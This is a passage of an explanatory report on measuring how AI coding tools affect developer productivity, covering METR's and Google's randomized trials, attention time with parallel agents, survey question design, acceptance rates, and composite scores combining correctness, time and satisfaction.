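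When AI was allowed, developers in the trial could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial therefore measured the effect of allowing AI, which is slightly different from the effect of using it. In 44 analyzed recordings of tasks that allowed AI, developers did not use it 16% of the time. They used it in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks that did not allow it.

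The researchers estimated the effect with this regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log(forecast time without AI) + *ε*.

*T* is the time the task took, and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The constant *α* sets the baseline, *δ* describes how strongly actual times rise with the forecasts, and *ε* is the variation that remains. For two tasks with the same forecast, allowing AI changes the expected logarithm of the time by *β*, which multiplies the time itself by exp(*β*). The percentage change is therefore

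exp(*β*) − 1.

A *β* of about 0.174 means that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, since exp(0.174) − 1 = 0.19. The developers nevertheless believed that AI had made them faster. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, and other ways of calculating the standard error produce similar or somewhat wider intervals.

Converting *β* into a change in average time requires the leftover variation *ε* to have the same distribution in both conditions. The four-task example above violates this because times vary only with AI. In the METR trial, times were longer across nearly the whole distribution when AI was allowed, so the result did not come from a few very slow tasks.

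A direct comparison of the average times gives a much larger slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, because the coin flips put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. This imbalance is not unusual with 246 tasks, but it makes AI look slower than it was. The regression corrects for it by comparing tasks with similar forecasts, which is fair because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip.

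Task difficulty probably explains only part of the gap between 34% and 19%. Forecast times were about 9% longer for the AI tasks, and adjusting for that by dividing 1.34 by 1.09 still leaves a slowdown of about 22%. Much of the remaining gap may come from the use of logarithms, which give very long tasks less influence than an ordinary mean does.

The result also held when the researchers changed how they handled missing data. Reviewers had not yet reviewed 27 of the pull requests, so the researchers filled in the average post-review time for each condition. When they instead assumed an extra hour for every unreviewed task in one condition and none in the other, the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour.

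Abandoned tasks are harder to deal with. Developers failed to complete 13 assigned tasks and deliberately dropped another 24, including 11 that turned out too hard. If developers could have finished some of the hard ones with AI, leaving them out hides a benefit. Becker and colleagues asked the developers about the dropped tasks and reviewed them by hand, and found no sign that they were dropped because of whether AI was allowed. Among developers who completed every task they hadn't deliberately dropped, the slowdown was 21%.

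The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. The researchers analyzed 74 recordings, covering 84 hours, and labeled what developers were doing to within about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often. No single activity clearly explains the extra time alone. The breakdown also overrepresents short tasks, because the researchers labeled the shorter recordings first.

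Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the slowdown was greater on kinds of tasks they had done many times before. The projects were also large and complex, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experts relied on. Its output was unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.

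Developers may also have accomplished more in the extra time. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task. That difference was not statistically significant, and longer code isn't necessarily better, but two solutions to the same issue may not be equally thorough.

These results apply to the tools of early 2025. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March, before the release of Claude 4 Opus and long before today's agents. METR thinks AI was probably already helping developers more by early 2026.

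### Google's trial

Paradis and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2024 with 96 full-time Google engineers. They randomly assigned half to use three AI features in the company's code editor: completion, automatic adjustment of pasted code, and a box for requesting changes in ordinary language. All participants had to add a service that logs messages from a fictional product. The starting code, which they had not seen before, had 474 lines in ten files.

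Of the 96 participants, 93 finished, so unlike the GitHub Copilot trial, this one lost few people. Those who finished took an average of 96 minutes with AI, 16% less than the 114 minutes without it. A test on the logarithms of the times found a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.038).

The better-known figure of 21% comes from a regression that also adjusted for participants' seniority, daily coding hours and use of AI tools. Its *β* was −0.24, and 1 − exp(−0.24) = 0.21. The confidence interval for *β* ran from −0.51 to 0.03, or from 40% less time to 3% more, so the effect was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. The 21% figure is still the researchers' best estimate, but it is much less certain than it sounds when quoted without the interval.

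Individual times ranged from 4.4 to 271 minutes, and very short times can have a large effect on an average of logarithms. The average logarithm was 4.46, which corresponds to a geometric mean of about 86 minutes. The longest time is about three times that mean, but the shortest is only a twentieth of it, so the shortest lies much farther from the average on the log scale. In a group of 48 people, a single time of 4.4 minutes lowers the geometric mean by about 6%. Analysts should therefore find out what happened in very short sessions before including them.

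METR's interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, and Google's from 40% less to 3% more. They barely overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The tasks also differed. Google's engineers worked on an unfamiliar, precisely specified task and stopped when the tests passed, while METR's developers worked on code they had known for years and had to satisfy its reviewers. AI could plausibly help more with a task like Google's, but the tools and participants differed too, and two trials aren't enough to separate these influences.

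### Timing several agents at once

Both trials relied on the assumption that a developer mostly works on one task at a time, which is no longer true of many developers. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents at a Microsoft research organization, who estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several AI sessions running at once. They typically ran three.

The choice between elapsed time and *attention time*, the minutes a developer spends on a task, matters even more when the developer runs several agents at once. For example, three bugs might each take 40 minutes to fix without AI. With AI, the developer starts three agents at ten o'clock and spends 12 minutes instructing and checking each one, and all three fixes are ready at eleven.

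| What the researcher counts | Without AI | With three agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time of each task, added up | 120 minutes | 180 minutes | +50% |
| Elapsed time for the whole batch | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | −50% |
| Attention time | 120 minutes | 36 minutes | −70% |

The same hour of work counts as a slowdown or a large saving, depending on the measure. Elapsed time for the batch matters to someone waiting for the repairs. Attention time is closer to the labor cost, as long as the developer can use the other 24 minutes.

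Attention time is often difficult to measure. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai et al., 2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily, including four software engineers. Ten often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, though this could feel like wasted time. Eleven sometimes switched to another work task, and seven turned to their phones or social media. One said that a wait might last five seconds or an hour. Attention time should include watching an agent for errors, which is work, but not scrolling through social media. Switching to another task also takes time that is easy to miss, because the developer has to get back into each one.

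Self-reported times become less reliable when developers do unrelated work while an agent is running. In a later experiment by METR, this made it hard for some developers to say how long a task had taken.

Researchers can also estimate attention time from agent transcripts. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. The analysis divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person had written to several agents. This method is crude because someone who types a single line and leaves gets ten minutes, while someone who reads code for half an hour without typing may get none.

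A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. Dividing that estimate by the attention time gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people. The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents at once, and the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. The analysis treats these factors as upper limits because people chose tasks that suited AI, did some they would have skipped without it, and the model usually estimated longer times than humans did.

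An estimate of the engineering hours in a piece of work measures output, not the time spent on it. The research group Epoch AI estimated the engineering effort behind the daily contributions of 41 collaborators on a software project. The share of their working days that contained at least 24 hours' worth of work rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The collaborators did not actually work those hours, and Epoch AI did not measure how long the same work would have taken without AI.

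Parallel work also complicates trials that randomize task by task. If a developer works on one task without AI while an agent handles another in the background, the agent's questions interrupt the developer and lengthen the first task. The extra time counts against the condition without AI, so AI looks better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by randomizing whole batches of tasks or whole days, and recording both the attention time and the time until the last task is finished. They would need more working days to get the same number of comparisons, but developers could use agents as they normally do.

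## Asking developers about satisfaction and speed

Timing a task shows how long it took, but not how tiring it was, whether the developer enjoyed it or whether the result was worth having. Surveys can cover all of this, and a company can send one to thousands of developers in a day. But when developers answer a question such as "Has AI made you more productive?", they may have different things in mind.

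### Liking, ease, speed and value

A developer who answers yes when asked whether an AI assistant helps may like the tool, find the work easier, think they finish sooner, or think they produce something more valuable. Suppose a developer has an agent write tests for an old part of a program. They enjoy it and type very little, but the job takes three hours instead of two because the agent makes mistakes. One of the tests then catches a bug that would have reached customers. The developer could truthfully report that they were satisfied, spent less effort and produced more value, but took longer.

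Chen and colleagues asked developers at BNY Mellon how satisfied they were with GitHub Copilot and how much time it saved them per week. Nearly 3,000 responded. While 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so differences in reported time savings account for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied although they reported saving at most half an hour, and more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

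In the 11 interviews at the bank, several developers said they felt more self-sufficient with Copilot. One described the old way of getting help as "poking people individually" and then searching Google and Stack Overflow. Another had to ask Copilot the same thing four or five times to get a correct answer. The benefits also varied by task, which an average over all tasks hides. Copilot helped most with tests and documentation, where one developer said that a day's work now took an hour. It helped least with restructuring existing code, because most of the effort goes into working out what to change.

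Asking developers about each activity separately gives more detail than asking about their work overall. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice about six kinds of task. In both rounds, 69% thought they were spending less time on the six tasks overall. By the second round, 82% thought they spent less time writing code, but reviewing was the only task on which developers didn't report spending less time on average. Some participants had become less cautious about checking AI output, while others were spending more time checking it.

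Developers may find work easier without finding it more fulfilling. The field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) found that developers mainly associated AI with efficiency and a lighter workload, not with fulfillment. A survey should therefore report answers about ease and fulfillment separately, whatever weight satisfaction later gets in a combined score.

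### Questions that cannot register harm

Many surveys ask people how much they agree with a favorable statement. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) gave Copilot users 12 statements that each described a benefit, including "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." Someone who disagrees with this one may be working at the same speed as before or more slowly, and the answer doesn't show which. Wittig and colleagues make the same point about agreement items in general.

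The time question at BNY Mellon had a similar fault. Its lowest option was "No time savings", so a developer who lost three hours a week had to give the same answer as one who saw no change. The average saving therefore could not be negative, even if the tool slowed developers down overall.

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a better scale, from "Significantly decreased" to "Significantly increased." Of the 62 developers surveyed, 82.3% said AI had increased their productivity, and only two said it had decreased it. Positive answers therefore don't come only from one-sided questions. But the researchers had invited people who had previously said they used AI tools, and only 67 of the 1,231 invited completed the survey. Developers who had tried AI and given it up were probably underrepresented.

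A two-sided scale can still be ambiguous. In the same survey, 14.5% said their time spent coding had increased. These developers might have become slower, or they might have had more time to code because AI took over other chores. A good question specifies the comparison, the period and the work it covers, as in these examples.

| What the researcher wants to know | Faulty question | Better question |
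|---|---|---|
| Liking | Do you agree that the assistant is a pleasure to use? | How satisfied or dissatisfied are you with the assistant? |
| Ease | How much effort does the assistant save you? | Did your last task with AI take less, the same or more effort than it would have without AI? |
| Speed | How many hours do you save per week? | Did AI shorten or lengthen your last task, or make no difference? By how many minutes? |
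| Value | Does AI make you more productive? | How long would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's? |

Researchers also need to be careful when averaging numerical answers. At the end of METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues asked developers to enter 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference. Suppose one developer answers 2 and another answers 0.5. The mean is 1.25, which looks like a 25% gain in speed. If the answers are converted into relative task times, they become 0.5 and 2, and the mean of 1.25 now looks like a 25% increase in time. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, which is correct because the two effects are equal in size and opposite in direction.

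### What developers believed in METR's 2025 trial

Well-worded questions let developers report harm, but only if they have noticed it. Before the trial, developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%, although the measured time had risen by 19%.

Outside experts were even more optimistic. Becker and colleagues gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts detailed information about the trial and offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

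Screen recordings confirmed that developers could report how long a task took. But to estimate time saved, they had to imagine how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, which they could not observe. They might have worked out the time saved from their own records, but a 20% difference is hard to see with only a few tasks of very different sizes in each condition.

Developers were better at comparing tasks. Forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The tasks where developers had forecast the largest savings from AI showed no slowdown. The groups were small, so this is only suggestive, but developers may be able to tell a company where AI helps most even if they misjudge its average effect.

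Some developers may have mistaken ease for speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that developers got some value from it, since a mistaken belief about speed probably wouldn't explain so high a figure by itself.

The gap between the developers' average estimate and the measured effect was 39 percentage points. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the lower end of the confidence interval, their average estimate was still 22 points too optimistic. But this gap can't be used to correct other surveys, because it comes from only 16 developers using early-2025 tools. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with an experiment using the same people and the same measure of productivity. The gap could be smaller or larger with today's agents.

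### Perceived and objective results across studies

The literature as a whole shows a similar but smaller difference. Of the 90 perceived results that Wittig and colleagues counted, 64 (71%) were positive, compared with 42 of the 77 objective results (55%). Negative results made up 7% of the perceived results and 14% of the objective ones. One-sided questions may be part of the reason, because they give developers no clear way to report harm.

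The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated all 167 results as independent. They came from only 27 papers, and results from the same paper share participants, tools and tasks. A paper with ten positive survey answers counts as ten positive results, although it is much weaker evidence than ten separate studies. Wittig and colleagues therefore call the analysis exploratory.

The perceived and objective results also often concern different things. A survey might cover speed while a repository analysis counts bugs, and both could be right. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about relying on surveys alone, but it doesn't show that developers overestimate their productivity by 16 percentage points.

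### Does accepting suggestions mean getting more done?

Code editors can record how often a developer accepts an assistant's suggestions, which would be a convenient replacement for surveys and timing. Ziegler and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub, tested how well such records match developers' own impressions. They emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview in early 2022 and matched 2,047 survey responses to usage records. They averaged each person's answers to the 12 statements into a score for perceived productivity.

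Acceptance rate, the number of suggestions a developer accepts divided by the number the assistant shows, predicted perceived productivity better than any other measure in the study. The correlation was 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes had practically no correlation with perceived productivity.

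Ziegler and colleagues propose that a flawed suggestion can still be a useful starting point, perhaps more useful than a correct but obvious line. Their data also fit another explanation, that developers may remember accepting a suggestion but not correcting it later.

This finding doesn't validate the acceptance rate as a measure of output, because the researchers compared it with what developers believed, not with what they produced. Even if perceived productivity had a correlation of 0.5 with real output, a correlation of 0.24 between acceptance and perception would leave almost everything open. If *r* is the correlation between acceptance and output, these two numbers only require that

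0.24 × 0.5 − √((1 − 0.24²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≤ *r* ≤ 0.24 × 0.5 + √((1 − 0.24²)(1 − 0.5²)),

which means that *r* could lie anywhere between −0.72 and 0.96. Researchers would have to measure output directly to find out.

Companies can also raise the acceptance rate without helping developers. If an assistant splits each suggestion in half and shows the halves one after the other, a developer may accept two suggestions instead of one. Ziegler and colleagues give this example and advise against using the rate as the only measure of quality, though they consider it suitable for comparing small changes to the same assistant. The rate is less useful for agents, which often edit files directly instead of offering suggestions one by one.

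### Effort that developers may not notice

Developers may misjudge their effort as well as their time. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared self-rated effort with a reaction-time test. Twenty computer science students each read six short Java programs, three with the chatbot Gemini and three without it, and took a quiz on each program without using AI. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated and the student pressed a button. People usually respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention, so a longer delay indicates a higher mental load.

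Students' reaction times were 11.2% longer in the tasks with AI, even excluding the time they spent typing to the chatbot. During the quiz, when nobody had access to AI, students were still 6.9% slower if they had used it to read the program. They may have understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. Yet their ratings of workload and difficulty after each task did not differ significantly between conditions.

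White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra load. The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the researchers had 8,048 reaction times but only one set of ratings per task, or 120 sets in total. With so few ratings, they could easily have missed a modest difference in perceived effort. The ratings also don't establish that the tasks felt easier with AI, despite the paper's title.

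Extra mental load can come from engaging more closely with the code, so it isn't always bad. Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 on the quiz with AI and 3.23 without it, but perfect scores on about half the tasks created a ceiling effect, so the quiz couldn't show whether the extra load helped them. They also used the chatbot on a separate screen, which may demand more attention than an assistant inside the code editor. The experiment gives researchers a reason to check self-rated effort against another measure, but it can't show how much effort professionals spend supervising agents.

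### METR's 2026 survey of speed and value

Even an accurate report of speed can mislead about what AI is worth to an employer. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, meaning that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. Reported gains in value were smaller, with a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR defined value broadly as what the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

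The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 10% of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If the rest of the work is no faster, the average gain in speed is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9.

The researcher has done work in one week that would have taken nearly four weeks before AI, but most of it is a website that nobody would have considered worth three weeks of effort. Conversely, if AI makes a valuable project possible for the first time, the time saved on ordinary tasks understates the benefit.

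Value is closer to what employers want to know, but respondents find it harder to judge. Many seem to think of speed even when asked about something else. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and many described doing the same work faster. One said they could do all their current work without AI, only more slowly.

METR therefore asked about value in three ways. The first question was how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The third was what fraction of last month's value they would have produced in one month without AI. The answer to the third should be roughly the inverse of the answer to the first, so someone who would have needed two months should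 answer about half. The answers to the three questions were moderately correlated, but those to the first and third differed noticeably.

Respondents can give consistent answers that are all too high, and METR found some signs of this. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or had different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so people with a strong interest in AI may be overrepresented.

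Respondents also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate relies on year-old memories, so the apparent growth is uncertain. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts match what they later report.

### What timing misses

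Despite these problems, METR considers surveys a useful complement to experiments because they are cheap and can answer questions that other methods can't. Well-being is the clearest example. A developer interviewed by Sergeyuk and colleagues triple-checked code written by AI and still felt uneasy about it. A system architect valued AI as a programming partner "without social pressure", which he thought especially helpful for neurodivergent people. Completion times wouldn't capture either reaction, but both could affect whether people stay in a job.

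Researchers can rely less on developers' memory by asking about effort while the work is fresh, rather than asking a general question at the end of the year. In METR's 2025 trial, developers rated each task's effort from 1 to 5, with examples to make the ratings comparable. A 1 was something like a simple text change on a web page, and a 5 was redesigning a major system.

Surveys can also track changes that happen too slowly for an experiment to capture. Chen and colleagues suggest asking which questions developers still take to their teammates, how much time they spend rewording prompts, and whether they still understand code that AI largely wrote. A company that repeats these questions every few months may notice that developers are losing their understanding of the code before a serious failure reveals it.

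METR recommends also asking managers or productivity researchers about value, because they may give more grounded answers than the developers. But a manager who chose the tool has a reason to judge it favorably, so it helps to ask several people about the same work.

Researchers can also ask people how much salary they would give up to keep their assistant. The median respondent in METR's survey would have given up an estimated 29% to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied enormously and partly because employers, not employees, receive much of the value. For a future survey, it suggests making the choice real by taking away some people's access for a month, and asking employers the question too.

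## Combining correctness, time and satisfaction in one score

Researchers who measure correctness, time and satisfaction may find that AI improves some of these outcomes and worsens others. In a hypothetical study, developers without AI get 70% of the work right, take 60 minutes per task and rate their satisfaction at 3.5 out of 5. With AI, they get 65% right, take 40 minutes and rate their satisfaction at 4.3. Researchers can combine the three results in a *composite score*, one number calculated from several outcome measures, but whether AI appears to help overall then depends on the formula they choose.

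### Why people want one number

Sauro and Kindlund (2005), in *A Method to Standardize Usability Metrics Into a Single Score*, developed a composite score for usability tests while working at the software companies PeopleSoft and Intuit. They wanted business leaders to track usability alongside figures such as revenue and support costs, but separate measures on different scales were hard to digest and made products difficult to compare. A manager deciding which of two AI assistants to buy has the same problem, and has to weigh speed against errors even without a formula.

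Researchers also have statistical reasons to use a single score, which the psychologists Liesefeld and Janczyk (2018) set out in *Combining speed and accuracy to control for speed-accuracy trade-offs(?)*. A study that tests correctness and time separately has two chances to find an effect by luck. If the assistant makes no difference and the tests are independent, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is almost 10%. Researchers can halve the threshold for each test, but then they miss more real effects. A single score chosen in advance requires only one test.

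A composite can also detect an effect that is split between two measures. Suppose half the developers use the time AI saves them to finish early, and the other half use it to check their work. The averages for time and correctness would each show only part of the benefit, and a small study might miss both parts.

### Correct work per minute

The simplest composite divides correct results by time. Psychologists call it the *rate-correct score*:

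rate-correct score = number of correct results / total time spent.

In the invented study, developers produce 0.70/60 = 0.0117 tasks' worth of correct work per minute without AI and 0.65/40 = 0.0163 with it, an increase of 39%. Weber and colleagues reported a similar measure, requirements per minute.

The *inverse efficiency score* turns the fraction upside down:

inverse efficiency = average time / proportion correct.

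This gives 85.7 minutes per correct task without AI and 61.5 minutes with it, or 28% less. The 39% increase in rate and the 28% decrease in time describe the same result. Psychologists usually calculate inverse efficiency using only the time spent on correct answers. If they include all the time, it equals 1 divided by the rate-correct score.

Both scores have units that anyone can understand, but they contain a hidden assumption about errors. If *T* is the average time and *C* the proportion correct, then

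*T*/*C* = *T* + (1 − *C*) · (*T*/*C*).

The second term penalizes errors by adding, for each failed task, the average time it takes to produce a correct one. This would be right if developers noticed every failure immediately and started again with the same chance of success. But wrong code can go unnoticed for months and do damage in the meantime.

Rates also favor people who submit their work early. A developer who submits a half-correct program after 10 minutes produces three tasks' worth of correct work per hour. One who submits a fully correct program after 40 minutes produces 1.5, although a customer might be able to use only the second program.

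Inverse efficiency is also undefined for a participant who gets nothing right, because the score is *T*/0. This can easily happen in small programming studies, where developers attempt one or two tasks, but is rare in laboratory experiments where each person makes a hundred quick decisions. Excluding these participants would remove the worst results from the comparison, so researchers should use the rate-correct score, which is zero for them, or calculate inverse efficiency for each group as a whole.

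### Speed–accuracy trade-offs

People can often work faster by accepting more mistakes, which psychologists call a *speed–accuracy trade-off*. This makes performance hard to compare, because the faster person may be more able or less careful.

The Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?* illustrates this with three imaginary people looking for an English pea among sugar snap peas. Amy takes 422 milliseconds on average and is right 88% of the time. Rich takes 467 milliseconds and George 517, and both are right 95% of the time. Rich beats George, but whether he beats Amy depends on how much accuracy matters. Amy wins on inverse efficiency, with 480 milliseconds per correct answer to Rich's 492.

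Some psychologists prefer to add errors and time together instead of dividing one by the other. Vandierendonck's *linear integrated speed–accuracy score* (LISAS) converts errors into time:

LISAS = *T* + (*Sₜ* / *Sₑ*) · *E*.

Here *T* is a person's average time on correct trials and *E* is their proportion of errors. *Sₜ* and *Sₑ* are the standard deviations of that person's times and errors across trials. One simulated participant in Liesefeld and Janczyk's data averaged 357 milliseconds and made 29% errors, with standard deviations of 28.8 milliseconds and 0.454. The participant's score is therefore 357 + (28.8/0.454) × 0.29, or about 375 milliseconds.

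The *balanced integration score* (BIS), which Liesefeld and others introduced in 2015, compares each person with everyone else in the study:

BIS = *z*(correctness) − *z*(time), where *z*(*x*) = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation.

A *z-score* is the number of standard deviations by which a result is above or below the average of all participants and conditions. Someone who is one standard deviation more accurate and one standard deviation slower than average gets a BIS of zero. Rich ranks first by this score and Amy second, so two reasonable formulas give different winners for the same three people.

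### Liesefeld and Janczyk's simulations

Real data can't easily show which formula handles trade-offs best, because nobody knows how much of a difference comes from ability and how much from caution. Liesefeld and Janczyk therefore generated data in which they controlled both. They used the diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions between two options, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches the threshold for one answer or the other. They could increase ability by making the evidence favor the right answer more strongly, which makes decisions faster and more accurate, or increase caution by moving the thresholds farther apart, which makes decisions slower but more accurate.

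The researchers combined 60 levels of caution with six strengths of evidence. For each of the 360 combinations, they simulated 100 experiments with 20 participants who each made 100 decisions. A good composite score should change when the evidence gets stronger and stay the same when only caution changes.

One example in their paper compares two groups with equally strong evidence. The hasty group averages 353 milliseconds and 71% correct, and the cautious group 624 milliseconds and 98% correct. Inverse efficiency is 496 milliseconds for the hasty group and 638 for the cautious one, which makes the hasty group look 22% better, whereas the average BIS is zero in both groups.

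The full simulations gave similar results. All four composites detected real improvements. But when only caution differed, inverse efficiency and the rate-correct score showed spurious effects of up to *d* = 2, which is very large. LISAS was almost as sensitive to caution as time alone was. The spurious effects on BIS never exceeded *d* = 0.12. BIS did less well in comparisons of three levels of caution. It showed a statistically significant difference about 50–60% of the time, while the other scores almost always did.

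The way BIS standardizes the data may explain part of its success. When people within each group vary very little compared with the difference between the groups, the difference in *z*-scores approaches 2, whatever the original units. Suppose everyone without AI takes about 60 minutes and gets 90% right, and everyone with AI takes about 20 minutes and gets 89% right. The 40 minutes and the single percentage point both become a difference of about 2, so BIS comes out as a tie, although few employers would consider the two groups equal. Liesefeld and Janczyk acknowledge that BIS may overcorrect when a trade-off and a real improvement occur together. The problem would be less extreme in a real study because developers usually vary a lot.

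### From split-second decisions to programming

The simulated participants had at most about three and a half seconds to choose between two answers, so a guess would have been right half the time. A developer works for minutes or hours, can be partly right, and can run tests and fix mistakes before submitting. Guessing almost never produces a working program. A typical coding experiment also gives each person only one or a few tasks, which is far too few to estimate the trial-to-trial variation that LISAS requires.

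Liesefeld and Janczyk recommend combining speed and accuracy only when the same process affects both and people make more errors when they hurry. This is partly true of programming, since developers who rush their checks miss more bugs. But the time an agent takes also depends on how fast the provider's servers run, and the correctness of its code depends on the model. If a provider installs faster servers, the work speeds up without anyone becoming less careful, so there is no trade-off to correct for.

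Psychologists and employers also want different things from the score. A psychologist studying ability wants to remove the influence of caution, while an employer cares about the code developers actually deliver. If using an assistant leads developers to check less, the resulting errors are part of the assistant's effect, and a formula that cancels them out would hide information the employer needs. The simulations are therefore a good reason to use BIS in research on what developers can do with AI, but a weak reason to use it when deciding whether to buy an assistant.

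### Adding satisfaction

*Z*-scores have no units, so researchers can combine as many of them as they like, including satisfaction:

composite = *w*₁ · *z*(correctness) − *w*₂ · *z*(time) + *w*₃ · *z*(satisfaction),

where the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ add up to 1. Time has a minus sign because less of it is better.

Sauro and Kindlund used this approach for their *Single Usability Metric*, or SUM, which averages standardized values for task completion, errors, time and satisfaction. They developed it from four usability tests of financial and accounting software, in which 129 people worked on 57 tasks, for a total of 1,860 observations. People who took longer tended to make more errors, complete fewer tasks and be less satisfied. Across all the data, these correlations ranged in strength from 0.27 to 0.52, so the measures overlapped but none could replace another.

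Sauro and Kindlund chose the weights using *principal components analysis*, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in the data as possible. The best sum weighted all four measures about equally and captured 56% of the variation. They concluded that a simple average was good enough, but a simple average still misses at least 44% of the variation.

The equal weights in this analysis show only that the four measures contributed similarly to what they had in common, not that a failed task and an annoyed user do equal harm. The correlations also describe differences between people and tasks, not the effect of a new tool. People who struggle with accounting software tend to be slow, unsuccessful and unhappy, while an AI assistant may make its users faster but less accurate.

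A plain *z*-score depends on who else took part, so Sauro and Kindlund compared results with fixed targets. In a later version of the method, which Sauro describes in *10 Things to Know about the Single Usability Metric (SUM)*, every measure becomes a percentage. His example has these four parts:

| Measure | Raw result | Calculation | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 80% of attempts succeed | None needed | 80% |
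| Errors | 20 errors in 50 opportunities | 1 − 20/50 | 60% |
| Satisfaction | Average 5.6 of 7, target 5, standard deviation 2 | *z* = (5.6 − 5)/2 = 0.3 | 61.7% |
| Time | Average 50 seconds, target 80, standard deviation 40 | *z* = (80 − 50)/40 = 0.75 | 77.3% |

The last two percentages are the share of a normal distribution that lies below the *z*-score. The average of all four is 69.75%.

Setting the targets also takes judgment. If the analyst had allowed 60 seconds for the task instead of 80, the time score would have been about 60% and the total about 65%. For coding tasks, researchers could base the target on how long experienced developers took in a pilot, but a target set before agents became common may be so easy to meet that nearly everyone scores close to 100%. Sauro and Kindlund consider the definition of an error even more subjective, and tested a version of the score that left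 errors out. It captured 60% of the variation and gave satisfaction slightly more weight than the other two measures.

### Ordered levels

Researchers can give each solution a level that takes both correctness and time into account, instead of averaging the two. *Inferring Skill from Tests of Programming Performance* (Bergersen et al., 2011) combined time and quality into a performance score for each task, then combined the scores from many small tasks into an estimate of a developer's skill. The estimates correlated positively with developers' seniority, the amount of code they had written and their self-rated expertise.

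The method scores solutions on ordered levels, and a solution must meet the requirements of every lower level to reach a higher one. For example, a wrong solution might get 0, a correct one 1, a correct one within 40 minutes 2, and a correct one within 20 minutes 3. A wrong solution therefore always scores lower than a correct one, however quickly it was finished.

In a follow-up published in 2014, Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå had 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 Java tasks over two days. They analyzed the results with the Rasch model, which educational researchers also use for large school tests. In its simplest form, for tasks that people either pass or fail, the model is

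log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = skill − difficulty,

where *p* is the probability that a person passes the task. A version with several levels works in a similar way. The model estimates the skill of each person and the difficulty of each task from the same results. Among people who attempt the same tasks, everyone who passes the same number gets the same skill estimate, whichever tasks they passed. When people attempt different tasks, the model takes difficulty into account, so passing five of ten hard tasks indicates more skill than passing five of ten easy ones. But a precise estimate takes many tasks per person, and an AI study that lasts an afternoon rarely has them.

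The 2011 and 2014 studies measured developers' skill, not the effect of a tool. An experimenter could use their levels to compare how many solutions reach each one with and without AI, but the result would depend on where the experimenter set the boundaries. If most developers finish in 50 minutes without AI and 45 with it, a time limit of 40 minutes would hide most of the gain.

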